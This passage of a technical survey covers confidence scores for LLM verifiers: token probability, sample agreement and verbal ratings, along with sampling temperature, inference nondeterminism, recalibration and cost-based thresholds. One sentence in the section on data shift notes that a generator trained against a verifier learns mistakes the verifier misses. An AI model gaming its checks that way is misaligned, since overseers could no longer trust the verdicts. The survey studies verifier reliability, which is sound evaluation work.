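| SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.736 | | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Sequence probability was the best single score on all four datasets. The last column shows CoCoA, which multiplies the answer's negative log-probability by how much the answer differs from ten other samples. CoCoA was at most slightly better at ranking than sequence probability alone, and it did worse on mathematics.

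The combined verbal rating is the sum of the ratings of the samples that gave the majority answer, divided by the sum of all five ratings. On GSM8K, single ratings averaged 98.8, although only 65% of the answers were right. If every rating is 99 and three of five samples agree, the formula gives 297/495 = 0.6, which is the agreement rate. The improvement from 0.548 to 0.736 therefore comes almost entirely from repeated sampling.

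The methods did not score identical answers. On TriviaQA, answer accuracy was 50% with the single verbal rating and 61% with the sequence probability. The calibration figures are even harder to compare, because Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the sequence probabilities to fill the range from 0 to 1. Each answer's score therefore depends on the other answers in the test, and the ECE of the rescaled scores is a poor measure of how well calibrated the original probabilities were.

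Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, drew 15 extra samples for each of 1,000 questions from six benchmarks. They used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and only Gemini returned token probabilities. They had a verifier reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure" instead of giving a percentage, and scored these replies as 1, 0 and 0.5.

On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best sampling score for Gemini's answers, a normalised semantic entropy, reached an AUROC of 0.88, while the best verifier score reached only 0.51. Sampling also had a slightly higher F1 than token probability on all six benchmarks, though by only 0.01 on two of them. Among the token scores, the lowest token probability in an answer worked well on open factual questions but poorly on school mathematics.

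This is a weak test of verifiers in general. The prompt required a one-word reply, so the verifier couldn't work through the problem, and the score had only three values. Both models are also several generations old.

In more recent tests on reasoning models, the verbal rating did better than the agreement rate. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. Both scores improved with more samples, but the agreement rate started lower and was still behind at moderate numbers of samples. Combining the two worked best. With only two samples, the combination raised average AUROC by up to 12 points and beat either score alone with many more samples. The gains were largest in mathematics.

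### Comparisons on verdicts

Fewer studies compare the scores on a verifier's own verdicts. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does so for verifiers that choose the better of two replies, using 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks. The token probability and the verbal rating apply to the same verdicts, so this is a cleaner test than most. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

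| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC, token | AUROC, verbal | ECE, token | ECE, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 73.1% | 0.658 | 0.497 | 0.239 | 0.146 |
| RewardBench | 75.7% | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.210 | 0.128 |
| Chatbot Arena | 75.1% | 0.709 | 0.477 | 0.218 | 0.129 |

The verbal rating was better calibrated than the token probability, but it couldn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. If the verifier was overconfident throughout, the expected calibration errors (ECEs) imply an average token probability of about 0.97 and an average verbal rating of about 0.88. Rescaling could correct the token probabilities, but it wouldn't make the verbal ratings any better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

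The verifier answered with a single token and no reasoning trace, the setting where token probabilities should work best. Because a verifier may favour whichever reply comes first, Badshah and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose a verifier gives reply A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, so the verdict is still A, but with much less confidence.

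Averaging had better AUROC and ECE than counting the two verdicts for every verifier and benchmark. Counting shows only whether the two verdicts agree, so every pair that agrees gets the same score. Averaging also ranked verdicts better than the agreement rate among five runs with different example judgments, and it needed only two calls.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared verbal ratings with agreement over ten verdicts, using verifiers that reason first. By its ECE figures, the verbal rating was better calibrated in 20 of 32 combinations of verifier and benchmark, and the agreement rate in the other 12. The gaps could be large in either direction. On human preferences, Llama Scout had an ECE of 0.09 for verbal ratings and 0.32 for agreement, while Qwen 32B had 0.19 and 0.07. On RewardBench, high ratings looked well calibrated because the verifiers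 were usually right.

Radharapu and colleagues measured only the calibration of these scores, so their results don't show which score is better for detecting wrong verdicts. They left out token probabilities, which they considered unsuitable for verifiers that write a long text before giving a verdict.

Qi and colleagues compared confidence scores for three Qwen3.5 verifiers that checked text against evidence. The probability of the answer token had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49, below the chance level of 0.5, while a score built from the reasoning trace reached 0.56 to 0.70. Reversing the token score would raise an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.68, but it would raise 0.49 only to 0.51, and a user without labels wouldn't know which case applied.

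*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes why a token probability can fail to show that a decision was close. The study used a verifier that could return "conflicting" when evidence pointed both ways, and tried to measure how close the verifier had come to returning it. When the prompt asked for a single letter, the other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in ten billion. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text. In a second attempt, the verifier reasoned first, and the verdict token only repeated its conclusion.

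### Why the rankings differ

Whether the model reasons before it answers explains much of the disagreement about token probability. Token probability was a good score for short answers and direct verdicts, but a poor one in Qi's verification tasks and in classification with reasoning. A study that uses only one of these settings can make it look like the best method or the worst.

Agreement between samples depends more on the set of possible answers. With only two labels, wrong samples can't spread across many different answers as they can in trivia questions, and with four samples, the majority label's share can only be 50%, 75% or 100%. Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 extra samples and compared their meanings, which gives a much finer score. These differences probably explain part of why sampling works well in question answering but poorly in classification.

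Verbal ratings vary most with the model and the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B gave ratings near 99 for its mathematics answers, and the ratings Qwen2.5-7B gave its own verdicts were no better than chance. But the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested produced ratings that beat agreement. No study ran all these models on one task, so the differences could come from model size, training or the task.

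How a study counts ties can also decide the ranking, as it did when LLM-as-a-Verifier counted the ordinary judge's ties as misses. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) avoids this by leaving sampled verdicts out of its main comparison. A single yes or no reduces the probability behind it to one bit, so the paper uses the normalised probability of "yes" as its baseline. Comparisons should at least report how many distinct values each score takes and treat ties the same way for every score.

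The table compares the three scores for a user who has to choose one.

| | Token probability | Agreement rate | Verbal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Token probabilities from the model or service | Text only | Text only |
| Cost in model calls | None beyond the verdict; one more for a separate self-check or a swapped order | One per sample, typically 4 to 50 | None if written with the verdict; one more for a separate prompt |
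| Resolution | Nearly continuous, unless the software rounds it | At most one level per sample | 101 values on a 0–100 scale, of which models often use 8 to 28 |
| Usual fault | Close to 1 after a reasoning trace, for right and wrong verdicts alike | High when the model repeats the same mistake | Too high, and bunched on a few round numbers |
| Did best with | Short answers, and verdicts without a reasoning trace | Open or numerical answers and many samples | Classification with larger models, reasoning models with few samples, and ratings of arguments |

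## How sampling temperature changes verification accuracy

Every score in the table above depends on next-token probabilities, and therefore on the sampling temperature. A system with a generator and a verifier has two temperatures. The generator's temperature controls how varied the candidate solutions are. Best-of-N selection needs some variety, because a verifier has nothing to choose between if all ten attempts at the odd-number problem are the same three-case argument. The verifier's temperature controls how much its verdict on one fixed solution varies from run to run, which is rarely useful in itself. Results about one temperature may not hold for the other.

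### A verdict without a reasoning trace

Suppose a verifier judges 100 solutions with a single token and no trace. On 70 of them the right verdict has a logit 2 higher than the wrong one, and on the other 30 the wrong verdict is 2 higher. The temperature T doesn't change which verdict is more probable, and greedy decoding is right 70% of the time. A single draw picks the more probable verdict with probability

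p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2/T))

and its expected accuracy is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). At T = 1, p is 0.88. The verifier then gets about 61.7 of the 70 right and, by luck, 3.6 of the 30.

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured verdict | Accuracy, one draw | Accuracy, majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 59.2% | 68.1% |
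| 3 | 0.66 | 56.4% | 64.8% |

With 101 votes, accuracy returns to 70% even at T = 3. The vote matches the greedy verdict on every solution, including the 30 that greedy decoding gets wrong, so voting on direct verdicts uses more compute than greedy decoding without improving accuracy.

A higher temperature can also raise a bad verifier's accuracy by making its verdicts more random, without improving its ability to judge solutions. If the wrong verdict were the more probable one on 70 of the 100 solutions, greedy decoding would be right 30% of the time and a single draw at T = 2 about 41%.

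### Why a reasoning trace changes the picture

When the verifier reasons first, temperature also affects which trace it writes, and different traces can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the verifier is judging the solution that checks only three cases, and its first token determines what it checks. With probability 0.4, it recomputes the sum, gets 10,000 and accepts the solution. With probability 0.3, it looks for an induction step, and with probability 0.3, it checks whether three cases are enough, both of which lead to "not valid".

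Greedy decoding always recomputes the sum and always returns "valid". The verifier returns "valid" 61% of the time at T = 0.25, 47% at T = 0.5 and 40% at T = 1. The most common verdict changes at about T = 0.42, so a majority vote over many samples would accept the solution at T = 0.25 and reject it at T = 1, with the same model and prompt. The higher temperature improves accuracy here, but it would reduce accuracy if the most probable trace were the careful one. The mathematics doesn't show which case is more common.

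Long traces also have more chances to go wrong. Suppose one token is the right continuation and 100,000 others each have a logit 15 lower. The chance of sampling one of the others is 3% at T = 1, 82% at T = 1.5 and 98% at T = 2. Many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%. If the software applies this after temperature scaling, it removes all the unlikely tokens at T = 1 but keeps most of them at T = 2. Real logits are less uniform, but the example shows how text can stay coherent over a wide range of temperatures and then become incoherent quite suddenly as the temperature rises.

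### A test from 0.01 to 3.0

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran verifiers at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The two main verifiers, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, judged pairs of replies to 500 questions in three formats. In pairwise comparison, the verifier picks the better reply or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it rates each reply from 1 to 10 and the software compares the ratings. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference answer. Each format had one prompt that asked only for the verdict and another that asked for a brief explanation first. Li and colleagues ran every combination ten times, using different random seeds and a fixed top-p of 0.95.

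They measured how often the verdict matched the label, how often two successive runs gave the same verdict, and how often the software couldn't extract a verdict from the output. Their "agreement rate" is the match with the label, not the agreement among repeated samples.

The labels for the 350 MT-Bench questions came from people. The table shows the published results for these questions, averaged over the three formats. Each cell gives the percentages at temperatures of 0.01, 1.0 and 3.0.

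| Verifier and prompt | Match with label | Same verdict in successive runs | No readable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, direct | 58 / 57 / 55 | 96 / 91 / 77 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, explanation first | 57 / 56 / 49 | 92 / 85 / 61 | 3 / 5 / 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B, direct | 56 / 55 / 54 | 99 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, explanation first | 54 / 54 / 52 | 96 / 89 / 74 | 0 / 0 / 6 |

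Raising the temperature, up to 1.0, changed the stability of the verdicts much more than their average agreement with the human labels. This can happen because the verifiers already disagreed with people often, so a flipped verdict sometimes corrected a mistake and offset some of the errors that other flips introduced.

Gemma's direct verdicts were least stable in single-answer grading. At a temperature of 1.0, its successive verdicts on MT-Bench matched 87% of the time in this format and 99% of the time in pairwise comparison. If both replies get ratings around 7, a one-point change in either rating can create or break a tie.

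The other 150 questions came from MMLU-Pro, with answers written by small open models. They had no human labels, so Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct answer and asked it which of two model answers was better. Results on these questions therefore measure how well the verifiers match GPT-5.4's preferences. This matters most when both answers are right or both are wrong and the choice depends on presentation.

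Raising the sampling temperature from 0.01 to 1.0 changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in 21 of the 24 combinations of verifier, format and prompt across the two datasets. In the other three, all on MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by three, four and six points. Consistency fell in all 24 combinations.

Even at a temperature of 0.01, 25% of Qwen3-Next-80B's pairwise verdicts on MMLU-Pro were unreadable when the prompt asked for an explanation, compared with none when it asked only for the verdict. The prompts required output in JSON, a strict data format that formulas in an explanation can easily break, but Li and colleagues do not establish the cause.

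#### What happened to the unreadable verdicts

Li and colleagues give a formula that counts an unreadable verdict as a failure to match the label, but their results don't fit it. With reference-guided grading and an explanation, Qwen3-Next-80B had no readable verdict in 49% of its runs on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 3.0, yet its reported match rate was 44%. Under the formula, 44 of every 51 readable verdicts, or 86%, would have to be right, compared with 72% at a temperature of 0.01. This would mean that the temperature that made about half the verdicts unreadable also made the rest far more accurate.

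It is much more likely that they left unreadable verdicts out of the average. Their appendix supports this, listing 18,000 entries per format for the error rate but only 17,954 to 17,991 for the match with the label. Under the printed formula, a question with no readable verdict would count as zero and still have an entry.

Unreadable runs matter when using these figures to choose a temperature. When Qwen3-Next-80B gave pairwise verdicts with an explanation on MT-Bench at temperature 3.0, a reported 53% of its readable verdicts matched the label. But the software could not read 37% of the runs, so only about a third of all runs gave a readable verdict that matched, compared with about 57% at 0.01. Repeating each failed run until the software can read the verdict would bring the share closer to 53%, but would take extra runs.

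#### How much temperature matters

Li and colleagues also used a causal inference method to compare temperatures of 1.5 and above with lower ones, and added a third verifier, Qwen3-30B. With the direct prompt, the higher temperatures lowered agreement with the labels by about 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero, and raised the rate of unreadable verdicts by 1.3 points. When the prompt asked for an explanation first, agreement fell by 2.9 points and the rate of unreadable verdicts rose by 8.6. Consistency fell by 13 to 14 points with either prompt. The causal method adds little here because the researchers set the temperature themselves and tested every combination, so a simple difference between averages would estimate the same effect.

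They also report correlations of −0.82 to −0.93 between temperature and the match with the label. A correlation measures how regular a decline is, so even a tiny decline can produce a strong one. Gemma's correlation was −0.90, but its average match on MT-Bench fell by only about one point between temperatures 0.01 and 3.0.

Li and colleagues suggest that a verifier reasons more thoroughly at high temperatures, and they recommend such temperatures for judgments that need deeper reasoning. Their printed examples support this only weakly. In one, two assistants had to give the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, which is 35/36. One answered 1/3 and the other answered 1. At temperature 0.01, Qwen3-30B identified both errors and preferred the second assistant for its method. At 3.0, it wrongly credited the second assistant with the correct result and concluded that this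 assistant was better, yet Li and colleagues report its verdict as a tie. They read the tie as a sign of deeper thought, but it looks more like a random slip because it contradicts the reasoning before it.

They also propose voting over several samples at a high temperature, which they think may be more robust than one run at a low temperature, but they did not test this. As the example with the three checks showed, such a vote could give a better or worse verdict than greedy decoding.

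### Average accuracy in other tests

In an earlier study, summarised by Li and colleagues, Wei and colleagues tested verifiers at temperatures from 0.0 to 0.7. Accuracy and self-consistency both peaked at 0.1, but the differences were small. The peak may well be noise and is a poor reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human ratings with those of a Llama and a Gemini model at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature had little effect on agreement with people on any of the rating scales. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that sampled judgments matched human preferences better than deterministic ones. The two findings are compatible if the sampling method combines several draws, because averaging ratings can break ties that a single greedy rating leaves.

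The idea that temperature hardly matters below 1.0 goes back to a study of problem solving, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024). Nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, answered multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy showed no significant overall change between temperatures of 0.0 and 1.0. Above 1.0, GPT-3.5's text rapidly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

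Eight of the nine models answered only 100 questions, and the statistical test did not pair results for the same question at different temperatures. It would probably have missed a fall from 70% to 65%, as in the first example. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam and again showed no significant change overall (p = 0.403), though the test did find a difference on two of the exam's ten subjects. Renze and Guven traced this difference to individual questions that the model got either always right or always wrong at temperature 0.0 but only sometimes right at higher temperatures, while average accuracy stayed similar.

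The study is about the generator's temperature, and it used old models. Its recommendation to set temperature to 0.0 for reproducibility still makes sense for a verifier that gives a single direct verdict.

### Stability across repeated runs

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular solution will get the same verdict if it is checked again. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that in earlier retests, the rate of identical verdicts was above 95% at temperature 0 and as low as 70% at temperature 1.

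How often a model contradicts its own majority verdict varies widely between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini did so in an average of about one run in seven at a temperature of 1.0, but the medians for the two models were only 4% and 6% of runs. About three in ten questions always produced the same verdict, while for 28% the minority verdict appeared in more than a fifth of runs. On average, 11 votes were enough to match the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability, but the most variable questions needed 15. Lowering the temperature to 0 made reversals less frequent but did not eliminate them. The test deliberately used two good replies to each question to make the choice hard. It also randomized the order of the replies between runs, so some reversals probably came from the order and would occur at any temperature.

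A higher temperature mostly adds noise to ratings and barely changes their average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 11 verifiers mark essays at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeated markings at 0.7, but the average mark shifted by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point range.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a verifier that rated how much a reply flattered the user. The verifier rated 30 replies five times at each temperature. The standard deviation of a reply's five ratings averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between the mean rating and the intended level of flattery stayed at about 0.88. The replies were easy to rank because they came from only three widely separated levels. Averaging five ratings also removed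 much of the noise in a single rating.

Some inconsistency does not come from sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. It measured instability within a pair of replies and, separately, verdicts that don't fit into a single ranking. For the 4-billion-parameter model, instability on the harder set was 0.378 or 0.379 at every temperature, so lowering the temperature would not reduce it.

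#### One setting, different effects

Lowering the temperature makes some models' ratings more consistent but has little effect on others'. In *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026), five models rated answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model rated each answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings varied at 1 but hardly at all at 0. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's ratings were also more stable at 0. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the variability barely changed, and Haiku's completeness ratings varied slightly more at 0 than at 1. Each model's mean ratings were similar at both temperatures.

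At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers the same rating in every run, but it gave a few a 1 in some runs and a 0 in others. Although the average spread in ratings looked small, a company that used the rating to decide whether to show customers an answer would show those few answers to some customers and withhold them from others.

Lau's data are private and most of the results appear only in charts, so the size of these effects is hard to judge. Some outputs also broke the required format, causing parsing errors that led to miscalculated ratings. Part of the measured variation may therefore come from the parsing software.

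Claude Haiku 4.5 was very stable in another test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature 0, and raising the temperature to 0.3 had little effect. The task probably explains much of the difference in stability. In five marking runs at temperature 0, reported in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), between 89% and 93% of short physics questions got the same mark every time, and most of the other marks differed by a single point. None of the essay scripts got the same total in all five runs, and the totals had a mean standard deviation of about three marks. Like essay quality, completeness, the criterion that varied most in Lau's study, is a matter of degree.

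The effect of temperature may also depend on how the model is run. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three open models, run on the researchers' own software, became steadily less stable as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. GPT-4, which the researchers used through its provider's service, varied about equally at every setting.

### A safety grader with no temperature set

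A verifier may run at temperature 1.0 only because nobody set it. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, the open-source software that Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes for safety evaluations. It uses a language model to grade replies as pass or fail, and such verdicts can influence whether a company deploys a model. The code sent no temperature or random seed to the grader, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the grader's verdicts on items near the pass/fail boundary disagreed up to about 50% of the time, so a single verdict on such an item can be close to random.

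Tamba then tried setting the temperature to 0. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, this reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. One or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs even with top_k = 1, which keeps only the most probable token at each step and should force greedy decoding.

The result shows that setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough to make a pass or fail verdict reproducible. It doesn't show how often the grader's verdicts change on an ordinary set, because the seven items were chosen for being borderline. Tamba recommends that evaluation software report, alongside the scores, how often the grader gives different verdicts on the same item.

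### Why temperature zero still varies

In theory, greedy decoding of the same prompt by the same model always gives the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why commercial services don't do this. As background, computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum slightly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

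The same prompt can produce slightly different logits when sent twice, mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a lab quoted in the blog entry *11th September 2025* (Willison, 2025). A server processes the requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions for each request. This can happen on any type of processor. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor runs many additions in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish, but the lab objects that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions that would cause this.

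The rounding difference is usually far too small to matter, except when two tokens have almost the same logit, because greedy decoding takes the higher one however small the lead. Suppose "pass" has a logit of 4.0001 and "fail" has 4.0000. A rounding difference of 0.001 is enough to swap them. At T = 1, both verdicts would have a probability of about 0.5, so the verifier had no real preference. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some verifiers changed their preferences between runs at temperature 0 and argues that this may not be a fault, since it can happen when the verifier rates two replies as about equally safe.

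That interpretation works best when the model gives its verdict directly. If the model reasons first, the near-tie can be between two seemingly unimportant words early in the reasoning. Samples that differ in that word can go on to make different arguments and reach different verdicts, each with a token probability close to 1.

Anyone who runs their own model can remove this variation by using software in which the result for one request doesn't depend on the batch. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a version built this way gave one unique completion, but a task took 42 seconds instead of the 26 it took with the default software. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) store a model's weights with 16 bits per number to save memory but do all calculations with 32 bits. This makes the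 rounding differences smaller, but neither method makes a verdict more accurate.

### Models without a temperature setting

According to Tamba, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let the user choose a temperature, so the usual advice to set it to 0 doesn't apply to them. Both Claude models in Lau's study, from the earlier 4.5 generation, still accepted the setting. Open-weight models always allow it, because the user controls the sampling software.

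Providers also differ in the sampling settings they allow and the defaults they use. Renze and Guven noted in 2024 that OpenAI's service had offered a temperature range of 0 to 1 with a default of 0.7 for GPT-3.5, and 0 to 2 with a default of 1.0 for GPT-4. According to documentation from the software company DataRobot, Anthropic's models reject requests that set both temperature and top-p, which some evaluation software always does. The experiment by Li and colleagues, which varied temperature at a fixed top-p, could not run unchanged on those models.

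A user who cannot set the temperature can still measure how much the verdicts vary. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, reports a check in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. The researchers count how often all four runs agree on the overall grade, on each pass decision and on each item of the marking scheme. Measuring agreement at each level is useful because a submission passes only if every relevant item passes. If a scheme has 20 items and each has an independent 1% chance of being rated differently in a second run, there is an 18% chance that at least one rating will change.

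### What temperature does to each score

Changing the sampling temperature can change what a confidence score means while barely affecting accuracy. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model answered 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, and wrote a probability with each answer. The same confidence scores apply to a verifier's verdicts, although this model was generating answers.

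As temperature rose to about 1.6, accuracy stayed within a point of 37% and the mean verbal rating stayed near 50%, but the agreement rate fell from 66% to 30%. A user who read the agreement rate as the probability that an answer was correct would have seen the model's confidence fall by more than half because of a sampling setting, even though its answers were right about as often.

Sarfati and colleagues attribute all of these figures to temperatures up to about 1.6, but the 30% agreement rate probably comes from the top of the range, 2.0. The correct answer to a question can't be more common than the most common answer, so average agreement can't be lower than average accuracy. Agreement of 30% is therefore impossible at 37% accuracy, unless the software grouped separately answers that the grader accepted as equally correct. Accuracy did fall above 1.6, so 30% agreement at 2.0 would not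 be a contradiction.

#### The agreement rate

For direct verdicts, every agreement rate approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0, so the score can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It also can't separate them at a very high temperature, where the samples for every yes-or-no verdict approach an even split. Suppose a verifier's right verdicts have a logit gap of 4 and its wrong verdicts have a gap of 1. The table shows the chance that ten samples all return the favoured verdict.

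| Temperature | Gap of 4 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 94% |
| 1 | 83% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.3% |

Unanimous agreement among samples is a useful sign of confidence at T = 1 but nearly useless at the other two settings. The best temperature for a confidence score can therefore differ from the best temperature for a single verdict, which is 0 in this example. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without the temperature and the number of samples.

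#### The token probability and the expected score

Temperature directly affects a token probability only if the software divides the logits by the temperature before reporting the probability. For a yes-or-no verdict without a trace, this division changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same. *Temperature scaling*, a correction that people fit to labelled examples afterwards, relies on this.

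The expected score is less robust, because changing the temperature can reverse how it ranks two solutions. Suppose a verifier gives one solution a 5 with probability 0.55 and a 1 with probability 0.45, and gives another a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3. At T = 1 the expected scores are 3.2 and 3.3, so the second solution ranks higher. At T = 0.5 they are 3.4 and 3.2, so the first ranks higher. Lowering the temperature moves each expected score towards the most likely rating, which is 5 for the first solution and 3 for the second. Expected scores are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

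#### The verbal rating

The verbal ratings were stable in the forecasting test but too high, with a calibration error between 0.11 and 0.15 across the temperatures. They were still informative, with an AUROC of about 0.76 at temperature 1.0.

Another experiment by Sarfati and colleagues may explain why the ratings changed so little. They made a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family skip its reasoning and answer immediately. Its confidence on each question was nearly the same as with a full trace (rank correlation 0.90). If the rating depends mostly on the question rather than the trace, sampling more varied traces will not change it much. Such a verifier could write two traces that reach opposite verdicts and give both nearly the same confidence.

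## Recalibrating a score and setting a threshold

A raw confidence score is easier to use when the user knows how often the verifier is right at each value. *Recalibration* estimates this from labelled examples. The user runs the verifier on a few hundred of them, records each score and whether the verdict was right, and fits a function that turns scores into probabilities. Some labelled examples have to be kept out of the fit to test the function, because it always looks better on the examples used to fit it.

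### Three ways to correct a score

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is the raw score, and the software fits a and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the score is already a probability, s is usually its log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)).

*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, divides the logits by a single fitted parameter, T. For a yes-or-no verdict, this means dividing the log-odds by T. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If fitting T to the labelled examples gives 2, the log-odds become 1.47, which is a probability of about 0.81. The same correction turns 0.99 into 0.91 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

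Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it can't correct a verifier that is right only 43% of the time when its score is 0.6. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the score's log-odds by a and then adds an offset b. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, it turns 0.6 into 0.43 and 0.95 into 0.73.

The fitted T is separate from the sampling temperature, so a fitted value of 2 is no reason to sample at 2. But a correction fitted to agreement rates at a sampling temperature of 0.7 may be wrong at 1.0, because the same verifier's answers agree less often at the higher temperature.

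*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose a verifier gives 20 verdicts at each of the ratings 60, 70, 80 and 90, and 50%, 65%, 55% and 80% of them, respectively, are right. The drop from 65% to 55% violates the assumption, so the method pools the verdicts rated 70 and 80 and assigns both ratings a probability of 0.60. The ratings 60 and 90 become 0.50 and 0.80.

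This flexibility makes isotonic regression more likely to fit noise. With 20 verdicts per rating, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the drop in the example may be due to chance. Platt scaling is usually the safer choice with a few hundred labels.

### The ranking stays the same

A strictly increasing correction preserves the order of the scores, including ties, so it doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on that order. Badshah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's verbal ratings had an AUROC of 0.497 when it compared replies on MT-Bench. The best an increasing correction could do with such ratings is to give nearly every verdict a score of about 0.73, the verifier's accuracy, which wouldn't help find the errors.

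Some corrections are not strictly increasing. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. Platt scaling can have a negative slope, which reverses the ranking. The reversal helps when wrong verdicts consistently get higher scores than correct ones.

Temperature scaling can also change how verdicts rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose one verdict has a single alternative 1.2 logits lower, and another has five alternatives that are each 3 logits lower. Their probabilities are 0.77 and 0.80 at T = 1, but 0.65 and 0.47 at T = 2. The effect seems small in practice. Radharapu and colleagues found that temperature scaling changed the AUROC of token probabilities by less than 0.015 for each of seven verifiers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

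### When the data shift

A correction can fail on new data if the share of valid solutions changes, even if the verifier hasn't. Suppose half of the labelled solutions were valid, and a recalibrated score gives a new solution a 0.8 chance of being valid, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one in ten of the new solutions is valid, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 0.44, and the probability is 0.31. A user who knows the new share can make this adjustment without more labels, as long as the distribution of scores within each group, valid and invalid, stays the same.

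No such formula works if the errors become harder to detect. A generator trained against a verifier learns to make mistakes that the verifier misses, so its incorrect solutions get high scores. Best-of-N selection has a milder version of this problem, because the verifier often overrates the highest-scoring solution. A score calibrated on single attempts will therefore tend to be too high for the selected solutions. In both cases the user needs new labels for solutions that the system accepts.

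### A threshold from costs

Once a score is a probability, the threshold follows from the costs of the possible mistakes. Suppose that accepting a wrong verdict costs 10 and having a person check it costs 1. Accepting a verdict with probability p of being right costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 only if p is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is

1 − (cost of a check)/(cost of a wrong acceptance)

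Applying the threshold to an uncorrected score can lead to accepting a verdict that should be checked. The raw score of 0.95 from the earlier example is above the threshold, but its corrected value of 0.81 is below it. Accepting such a verdict costs 1.87 on average, almost twice as much as checking it.

This calculation assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong in 5% of checks and each mistake also costs 10, a check costs 1.5 on average and the threshold drops to 0.85.

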